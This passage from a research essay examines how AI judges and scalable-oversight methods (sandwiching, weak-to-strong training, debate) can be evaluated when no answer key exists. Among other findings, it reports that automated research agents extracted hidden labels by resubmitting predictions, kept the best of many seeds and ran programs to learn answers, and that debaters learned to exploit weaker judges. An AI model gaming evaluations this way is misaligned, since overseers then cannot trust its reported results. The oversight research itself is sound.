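Such results are of limited use to an AI judge. If a proof checker can give the verdict, nobody needs a judge to grade the proof. Researchers could still use the verdicts as withheld answers by showing a judge only an ordinary written proof. But the written proof and the Lean proof may be different arguments. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The accompanying Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, so its correctness was no evidence that the written argument was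 sound.

### Tasks that nothing checks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. The paper mainly concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

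Its main example is deciding whether the next AI system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they have to combine many pieces of indirect evidence. Suppose they start with a 50% probability of scheming, then read ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work. If the researchers think there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and the papers are worthless if it is, the probability of scheming is about 10% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%). Treating the papers as independent would therefore make the estimate about a hundred times too low, even if each paper is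 accurate about its own experiment.

No reference answer exists for how much the ten papers share. The researchers may not have noticed the assumption, and an AI system that helped write the papers may miss it too.

Reference answers are no easier to obtain for questions of strategy. Suppose the director of a laboratory asks an AI system which of two research programmes to fund for the next ten years. Experts who read its recommendation will probably disagree about it, and whole fields have misjudged such questions before. Nobody can start from a known right choice and write the question to fit it, and there is no formal statement for a proof checker to verify. If the director waits ten years, they will learn how the funded programme went but not how the other would have gone. Small pilot projects could measure early progress, but the director would then have to judge how well early progress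 predicts later success.

This kind of judgement matters even in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Which problems deserve attention is also a matter of opinion, and Epoch AI removed a hypergraph problem from its benchmark after deciding that it wasn't notable enough.

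Researchers can get partial references for some fuzzy work. *Automated alignment* recommends tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for other people, so that the expert's verdict can serve as the known answer. It also recommends completed research projects. These are useful for experiments on oversight, but they require either an expert who can judge the work or a question that later research has settled.

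### A weaker argument that holds

The argument fails at step 2 if it is meant to cover every task. People can know the answer to a task they can't solve, as long as they understand the question and have good reason to trust some check on the answer, such as a multiplication, an outcome, a measurement or a proof checker. With step 2 corrected, the conclusion is that reference answers exist only where there is a trustworthy way to check them.

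Human ability to do a task is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reference answer to exist. In mathematics, reference answers already exist for problems far beyond human ability. In strategy, they are missing even for tasks well within it. Experienced people write plans and give advice every day, and some of them are presumably very good at it, but nobody can establish that a particular plan was the best one available.

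The limit can also move. More conjectures become eligible as mathematicians add definitions to Mathlib, and Wang and colleagues are considering adding Lean proofs to HorizonMath. Better measurement can also let an experiment settle what was a matter of opinion. Neither formalization nor better measurement seems likely to produce an answer key for ten-year research strategies.

For tasks that people can't solve, reference answers exist mainly where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. These tasks include some extremely difficult problems, but they aren't representative of the work that frontier AI systems do, so a judge's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest of that work.

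## Why accuracy measured against known answers may not carry over

A judge's accuracy can be measured with or without the answer key in its prompt. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.988 with the key and 0.791 without it. The first figure shows how well Opus compares answers with a key. Only the second is relevant to tasks that have no key, because Opus reached those verdicts by itself and the researchers used the key only to score them afterwards.

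But a judge can get this second kind of score only on questions that somebody has already answered. Such questions differ in several ways from frontier work that nobody can mark, and most of the differences make the judge look more accurate than it would be on that work.

### From 27% to 97%

Suppose a company runs a reference-free judge on 1,000 tasks and has reference answers for 300 of them. The company leaves those answers out of the judge's prompt, compares them with the verdicts, and finds that the judge was right on 270 of the 300, or 90%. The judge could in principle be right on all of the other 700 tasks or none of them, so its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

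The range is 70 points wide because 70% of the tasks have no reference, and it would be just as wide for a million tasks in the same proportions. If the company had picked the 300 tasks at random and then paid for their references, 90% would be a good estimate for all 1,000, give or take about 3 points. But these tasks have references because people could answer them, which probably also makes them easier to judge.

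Assumptions can narrow the range. If the judge is no better on the 700 tasks than on the 300, its overall accuracy is at most 90%. If its verdicts on the 700 are at least as accurate as a coin toss, its overall accuracy is at least 62%. The first assumption is plausible, but the second can fail. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that judges without references did worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning questions.

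### Questions chosen for their short answers

People who write test questions look for short answers that all experts accept, because otherwise they can't score the responses. They also tend to drop the cases where experts disagree. The finance study, for example, discarded the 13% of responses on which its graders reached no clear verdict. This is sensible in a study, but it removes the cases that are hardest to judge.

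A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the questions used to test it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three frontier judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses. On average, they were right 92% of the time on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, but 71% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences about safety. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since people often disagree about which response is better. Still, anyone who had seen only the RewardBench result would have greatly overestimated how well the same judges would score on PKU-SafeRLHF.

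Short answers also affect what counts as a correct verdict. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as right if its final answer matched the key. A judge that rejects a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer is therefore marked wrong, even though rejecting it would be correct if the task were to write a proof.

### Harder problems and more convincing mistakes

Zhou and colleagues gave problems from 12 benchmarks to 14 open models and GPT-4o, then had every model judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems got harder, judges accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions. The judges tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's, and they got their own answer wrong more often on harder problems. On the hard problems, judges made this mistake in 39.1% of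 the cases where they rejected a correct solution.

Judges' success at catching wrong solutions depended much more on which model wrote the solution than on the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' solutions often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot. Mistakes by strong models are harder to spot because the rest of the solution tends to be orderly and consistent with the early mistake. A company that measured its judge on last year's model could therefore badly underestimate how many wrong answers the judge will accept from this year's model.

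As the judges became more capable, their balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 on hard mathematics and barely rose on hard questions in the other subjects. All of these models are old, and a current judge would find most of the problems easy. But "hard" here means that the models of the day usually failed, and even the most capable models will continue to have such problems.

### Mistakes that judge and model share

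A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will accept the wrong answer. Known answers withheld from the judge can expose these shared mistakes, but on tasks without known answers, we see only that the judge and the model agree.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run from Stanford, and from 349 models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took the most confident errors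 of two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and counted how often ordinary AI judges gave the same wrong verdict.

| Measurement | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option when two models both err, Helm (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| Same wrong option when two models both err, Hugging Face (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% |
| Unanimous verdicts of nine judges that are right (Kohli) | 90.9% | 99.99% |
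| AI judges' verdicts that repeat Jev's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| AI judges' verdicts that repeat the Decider's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 86.5% | 47.9% |

(For the Kim rows, the last column assumes that models choose among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which explains part of the agreement but doesn't make it harmless.)

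Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when the models come from different companies, and Hossain and colleagues found the same among frontier judges in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so most of one judge's errors would also be the other's.

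Shared errors also give some models an advantage over others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark open-ended answers without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, but on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

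A second judge is therefore a poor substitute for a missing answer. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which.

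Some shared errors come from a choice of convention, such as which units to use, more than from a blunder. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference gave the same quantity per gram. Because the models all gave the same answer, no check based on agreement could have flagged the error.

Choosing judges that differ from each other somewhat reduces the errors they share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. The pairs with the most different writing patterns still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of frontier judges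 and small open ones. But the small judges were much less accurate, and a vote of all eleven judges was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

Goel and colleagues found that shared errors become only slightly more common on harder questions, so difficulty alone may not make this problem much worse. The growing capability of judges and models seems to be the larger cause.

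### Answers the judge has already seen

When test questions appear in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how this inflates benchmark results. It can inflate a judge's results too. A judge that remembers the answer to a question is in effect grading with a reference, even if its prompt contains none, so a test meant to measure its accuracy without references partly measures its accuracy with them.

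Several of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used had been public for years, so the training data of a judge trained since then probably includes many of their answers. Its accuracy on those benchmarks may therefore overstate its accuracy on problems nobody has solved, whose answers can't be in its training data. Researchers can reduce this error by testing judges on unpublished questions, or on questions about events after the judge's training data ended.

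### When right answers are rare

Suppose a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% grades 1,000 candidate answers. If half of them are right, it accepts 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 90%. If only one in twenty is right, it accepts 45 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so its precision falls to 45 out of 140, or 32%.

The judge's verdicts are correct 90% of the time in both cases, so someone who knew only that figure couldn't tell that two thirds of the accepted answers were wrong. That one in twenty answers is correct isn't an extreme assumption. When Google DeepMind marked 200 candidate solutions to Erdős's problems, 13 were right.

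To keep its precision at 90% in the second case, the judge could accept only 5 of the 950 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of labels. If the judge rejected all of 600 known wrong answers, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.5% (with 95% confidence). Those 600 answers would also have to be as convincing as the wrong answers it will judge at the frontier.

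Researchers often balance their test sets, which hides this problem. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges four right and four wrong solutions to each problem where they could. This works well for measuring the two rates, but a judge's precision on such a set is a poor guide to its precision in use.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

People could label a small sample of the judge's verdicts and use those labels to correct the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* works out how much labelling this can save.

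It starts from the judge's bias, the difference between the score the judge gives a model and the model's true score. For the judge in the last example, the bias is zero when half the answers are right, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. When one in twenty answers is right, the judge gives the model 14% instead of its true score of 5%, a bias of 9 points.

A judge's bias can change the ranking of models because it usually differs from one model to another. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers, which are right 80% of the time. Model A gets all of those questions right plus another 5%, and model B gets them right plus another 15%. The judge marks these extra right answers wrong, and it marks the models' wrong answers right because they match its own. So A is right on 85% of the questions but scores 95%, while B is right on 95% but scores 85%.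 The effect is milder in practice but visible. When Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of the questions in the test set MMLU, judged ten leading models, their order changed considerably.

The correction is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 answers and the judge accepts 60% of them. People then label a random 200 as right or wrong. The judge accepted 120 of those 200, but people labeled only 104 of the 200 right, so the judge's acceptance rate was 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 from 60 gives an estimate of 52%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000.

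What remains is random error, and here a good judge helps. The more closely its verdicts follow the truth, the less the correction varies from sample to sample. If *ρ* is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, and the judge has marked a practically unlimited number of answers, then the best possible weighting of judge and labels makes each label worth

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

ordinary labels. The paper proves that no unbiased method can do better without a more detailed model of the individual questions. In the example, suppose that the judge wrongly accepted 28 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 12. It was right on 80% of them, but *ρ*² is only about 0.37. The 200 labels are then as informative as about 310 would be without a judge.

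The main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5, so using the judge makes each human label worth at most two. For example, if a model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers and the judge is also right 90% of the time, each makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and *ρ*² is 0.44. People would still have to write about 560 labels to get the precision of 1,000 labels without the judge.

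In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, the source of the bookshop bill, using a judge reduced the number of labels needed by less than this limit, often far less. The only exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The reduction was larger when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict, but if the judged model was stronger than the judge, each label still counted for fewer than two labels used alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found something similar with another correction, which uses the judge's two error rates. On human votes between chatbots, none of seven judges improved on using the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test set.

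### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to answers that are either right or wrong, and to labels drawn at random from the tasks of interest. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, so that the judge's accuracy and the model's are comparable. A cleverer way of choosing which answers to label might reduce the number of labels needed somewhat further, but it rarely did much better in the paper's tests.

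The limit no longer applies if judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each label worth up to 20 labels. A proof checker is close to this ideal. An AI judge with an answer key may also come close, but someone has to write the key.

A frontier laboratory with enough money can tolerate the limit set by the theorem. Halving the number of labels is still useful, and a few hundred labels are often enough to estimate an average score. The problem is much worse when nobody can label any of the target tasks.

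### With no labels at all

Nobody can estimate the judge's bias on the target tasks without labels from those tasks. Suppose the judge accepts 14% of the candidate answers to a set of unsolved problems. Maybe 5% are right and the judge has the error rates from the earlier example, or 14% are right and the judge is perfect, or none are right and the judge accepts 14% of wrong answers. The acceptance rate is the same in all three cases, so collecting more verdicts wouldn't show which is true.

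So any correction has to use measurements of the judge's error from other tasks, and each way of doing this needs an assumption. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled set as on the unsolved problems. On a labelled set where half the answers are right, the example judge has an average error of zero, so the corrected score on the unsolved problems would still be 14%, almost three times the true 5%.

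*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends using the two error rates instead to calculate the true share of right answers from the reported share. Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or exactly 5%. This works however rare right answers are, as long as the two rates are the same on the unsolved problems. But those problems are likely to be harder, and their wrong answers more convincing. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers there instead of 10%, the reported share is 23.5% and the corrected share is 17%, although the true share is still 5%.

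The rates can differ even between two models answering the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates was 38 points on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 9 points on answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is barely better than guessing. The correction divides by this gap, so a 2-point mismatch in the reported share grows to about 5 points when divided by 0.38 and about 22 when divided by 0.09. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using rates borrowed from one model led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better.

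A more cautious approach assumes only a range for each rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. If the judge in the example accepts at least 80% of right answers and between 5% and 14% of wrong ones, a reported 14% means that between 0% and 12% of the answers are right. This range still depends on a guess about how bad the judge can be.

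### The case for transfer

Results on known answers still have some value. They can rule out judges that fail on solved problems, and there are reasonable arguments that some of what researchers measure carries over to unsolved ones.

A ranking of judges may carry over to new questions even if their accuracy doesn't. If one judge beats another on ten sets of questions with known answers, it is a sensible choice for an eleventh set without them. To support this, researchers would have to test the same judges on widely different sets and find a stable order. The evidence is mixed. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three frontier judges from different companies were the most accurate group on both RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF. But a group of three Gemini models from Google led the small open judges by 21 points on RewardBench and was level with them on PKU-SafeRLHF. Rao and Callison-Burch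 compared three ordinary AI judges on nine sets, and each came first among the three on at least one set, though some gaps were small. A ranking also can't show whether the best judge available is good enough to trust.

Checking may also stay easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the individual steps of their own solutions to frontier mathematics problems. The share of steps they checked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. A judge that accepted every step would already match the share written correctly, so this encouraging result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones. Better evidence would measure how often judges accept wrong steps and reject right ones on increasingly hard problems, and show no sign that their advantage over solvers shrinks. It would also help to know whether a judge has to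 work out its own answer first, as Zhou and colleagues' judges often did, because checking is then no easier than solving.

Finally, researchers can extrapolate. If a judge is right on 95% of easy problems, 90% of medium ones and 85% of hard ones, 80% is a reasonable guess for the next level. This requires a measure of difficulty that works without an answer key. Zhou and colleagues tried one and found the same trends with it. The trend must also continue, and in the same study one did not. More capable judges were steadily more accurate on medium problems, but accuracy levelled off on hard ones, so a straight line based on the medium problems would have overestimated the gains.

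Researchers can test an extrapolation by setting aside the hardest problems with known answers, predicting the judge's accuracy on them from its accuracy on easier ones, and checking the prediction. Several correct predictions in a row, with strong models writing the candidate answers, would be good evidence that the extrapolation holds for slightly harder problems. They would be much weaker evidence about how accurately the judge evaluates a ten-year research strategy, which differs from a mathematics problem in more than difficulty.

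## Experiments that hide the known answer from the overseer

A person who oversees frontier work can get help judging it by questioning the model, asking a second model to criticise the answer, or using her own imperfect verdicts to train a stronger judge. To test whether such help works, researchers imitate her situation using tasks with known answers. They choose an overseer, either a person or a weak model, who can't do the tasks reliably. The overseer works with a stronger model without seeing the known answers, which the researchers then use to score the result.

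### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design called sandwiching. The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. For example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking doctors or reading the medical literature. When they are satisfied, doctors check the model's advice. If it is bad, the researchers change the method and start again. Bowman and colleagues say the aim is a method that works "on the first attempt", with no experts to point out mistakes.

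Their 2022 experiment simplified the design by using answer keys instead of doctors and letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions about a 5,000-word story from a reading test called QuALITY. The QuALITY group had five minutes, although reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30, while the model had the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

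| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Some participants asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story. Others asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time. But participants also believed some false claims that the model stated confidently. When the researchers combined the participants' votes, only 81% of the 84 exam answers with the highest possible confidence (99%) were right.

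The researchers excluded one participant from each of the two groups of five, because both had beaten the model without help and so weren't really non-experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question. This barely improved accuracy (by 0.7 points between the first and second halves), but it showed participants which tactics were working, and nobody could give them that feedback on a superhuman task.

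Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options otherwise. Alone, they get about 57%. If they take the model's answer on everything they don't know, and it is right 57% of the time, they get 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. That matches the measured result, although nobody in the calculation ever detects a mistake by the model. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 97%, so people add 2 points to the model's accuracy instead of 18. (This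 assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't.)

Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions that needed specialist knowledge, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage but helped when GPT-4 was wrong. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even in the false ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar limit in fact-checking, where people were more accurate than the model only when the model's confidence was low.

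Sandwiching experiments can use tasks other than multiple-choice questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software and compares a model supervised by non-expert users with one supervised by experts. Software is harder to score than multiple-choice answers, because reviewing a large program takes considerable expertise and reviewers can easily confuse a programming error with a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

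### Small models that train larger ones

An overseer can also train a strong model on flawed verdicts and hope that it learns the task instead of the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of human overseers:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
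2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The method can work if the large model already learned to do the task in its earlier training. The labels then only have to indicate which task the overseer wants.

The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

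The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

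On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 0.25 of the gap when trained on the smallest supervisor's labels. This rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. In chess, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but could recover over 0.4 when the two models were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, usually recovering about 0.1. This result is the most discouraging of the three because the task is the closest to how companies train their assistants.

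The formula requires correct answers to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so nobody could calculate it for a task without known answers.

### Nine agents and an unlimited scoreboard

The withheld answers can also influence the choice of method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. They also tested a more extreme case on the language tasks, stopping training when the student scored best on the correct answers. This raised the share recovered by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. They call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method.

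Researchers can fool themselves without looking at any individual answer if they try many methods and report the best score. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and a team tries 100 useless methods, so every student is really right 70% of the time. On a test of 200 questions, luck moves each score by about 3 points, and the best of the 100 will probably score about 78%. The team would report recovering 0.4 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, when the true figure was zero.

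AI agents can now try methods much faster than people can. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a model one-eighth its size. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

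The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune against the test set. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the run that scored best. Others extracted labels by changing their prediction on one example and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was right, and if it fell, the old one was. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and so learned which ones worked without using the supervisor or the student.

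None of the researchers predicted these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had also included test questions from different sources to catch methods that relied on quirks of the data, but some of these methods for mathematics and coding passed anyway.

The better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. A second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. When they tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement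 was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they drew out the model's knowledge too crudely, so the result may not reflect a fundamental limit.

The agents evidently found some real improvements, but the 0.97 overstates how well their methods would work elsewhere. The fairest test of a method is to choose it using some tasks and then apply it once, unchanged, to different ones. That test still requires known answers for the second set. Researchers don't have those answers when, for example, they tune AI validators on *Humanity's Last Exam* and then use them on unsolved questions.

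### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In a debate experiment, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can expose them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions.

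| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers took some care not to use the withheld answers for tuning. They optimised the debaters to win, which requires only the judge's verdicts, and selected the human judges by their explanations and agreement with each other. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancy, persuasive models made them less accurate.

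But the judge lacked only access to the story. An AI judge that could read it was right 92.5% of the time, so the strong models weren't supplying reasoning beyond the judge's ability. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Few frontier tasks come with a text that settles the question so easily.

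*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In some, only the debaters could read the text, and in others the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. When the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate than answering alone, made no significant difference to another judge and made the weakest one less accurate.

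Consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant defends a false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, the judge was about as convinced by the model's wrong answers as by its right ones. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

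### Debates with stronger models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case with much better models, using programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and defended it, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, in points out of 100.

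| Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% of puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% of puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% of programs | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% of programs | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% of programs | 52.0% | −0.2 |

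(The last two differences are not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3.)

These gains can't come from access to a hidden text, so they are better evidence about oversight than the story experiments. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters particularly in training. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

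A critic that was better than the judge at solving problems didn't always help. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate, but checking the first requires solutions already known to be right or wrong. Without them, the judge may be deferring to a critic that is no more accurate than it is.

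People may benefit from debate even when weaker models don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about unfamiliar technologies. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. By design, about half began with a false belief about the broader topic.

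Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. Consultancy barely changed accuracy. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. When the second question was about a related statement instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in the simplest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed significance.

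Most of these experiments test only whether debate helps a judge, although debate's main purpose is to train better models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds a critique to ordinary training with an AI judge and finds that the trained model exploits the judge's mistakes less. Carro and colleagues, however, describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. A judge's scores can rise because the model's work has improved or because the model has become better at exploiting the judge, so researchers need known answers to tell which has happened.

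### What a failure or a success would prove

People have already solved nearly all of these tasks, which probably makes the results look better than they should. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models had probably been trained on human discussions of similar questions, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to elicit. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to elicit. Because models are trained on so much human writing, future models may also imitate human mistakes more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's mistakes.

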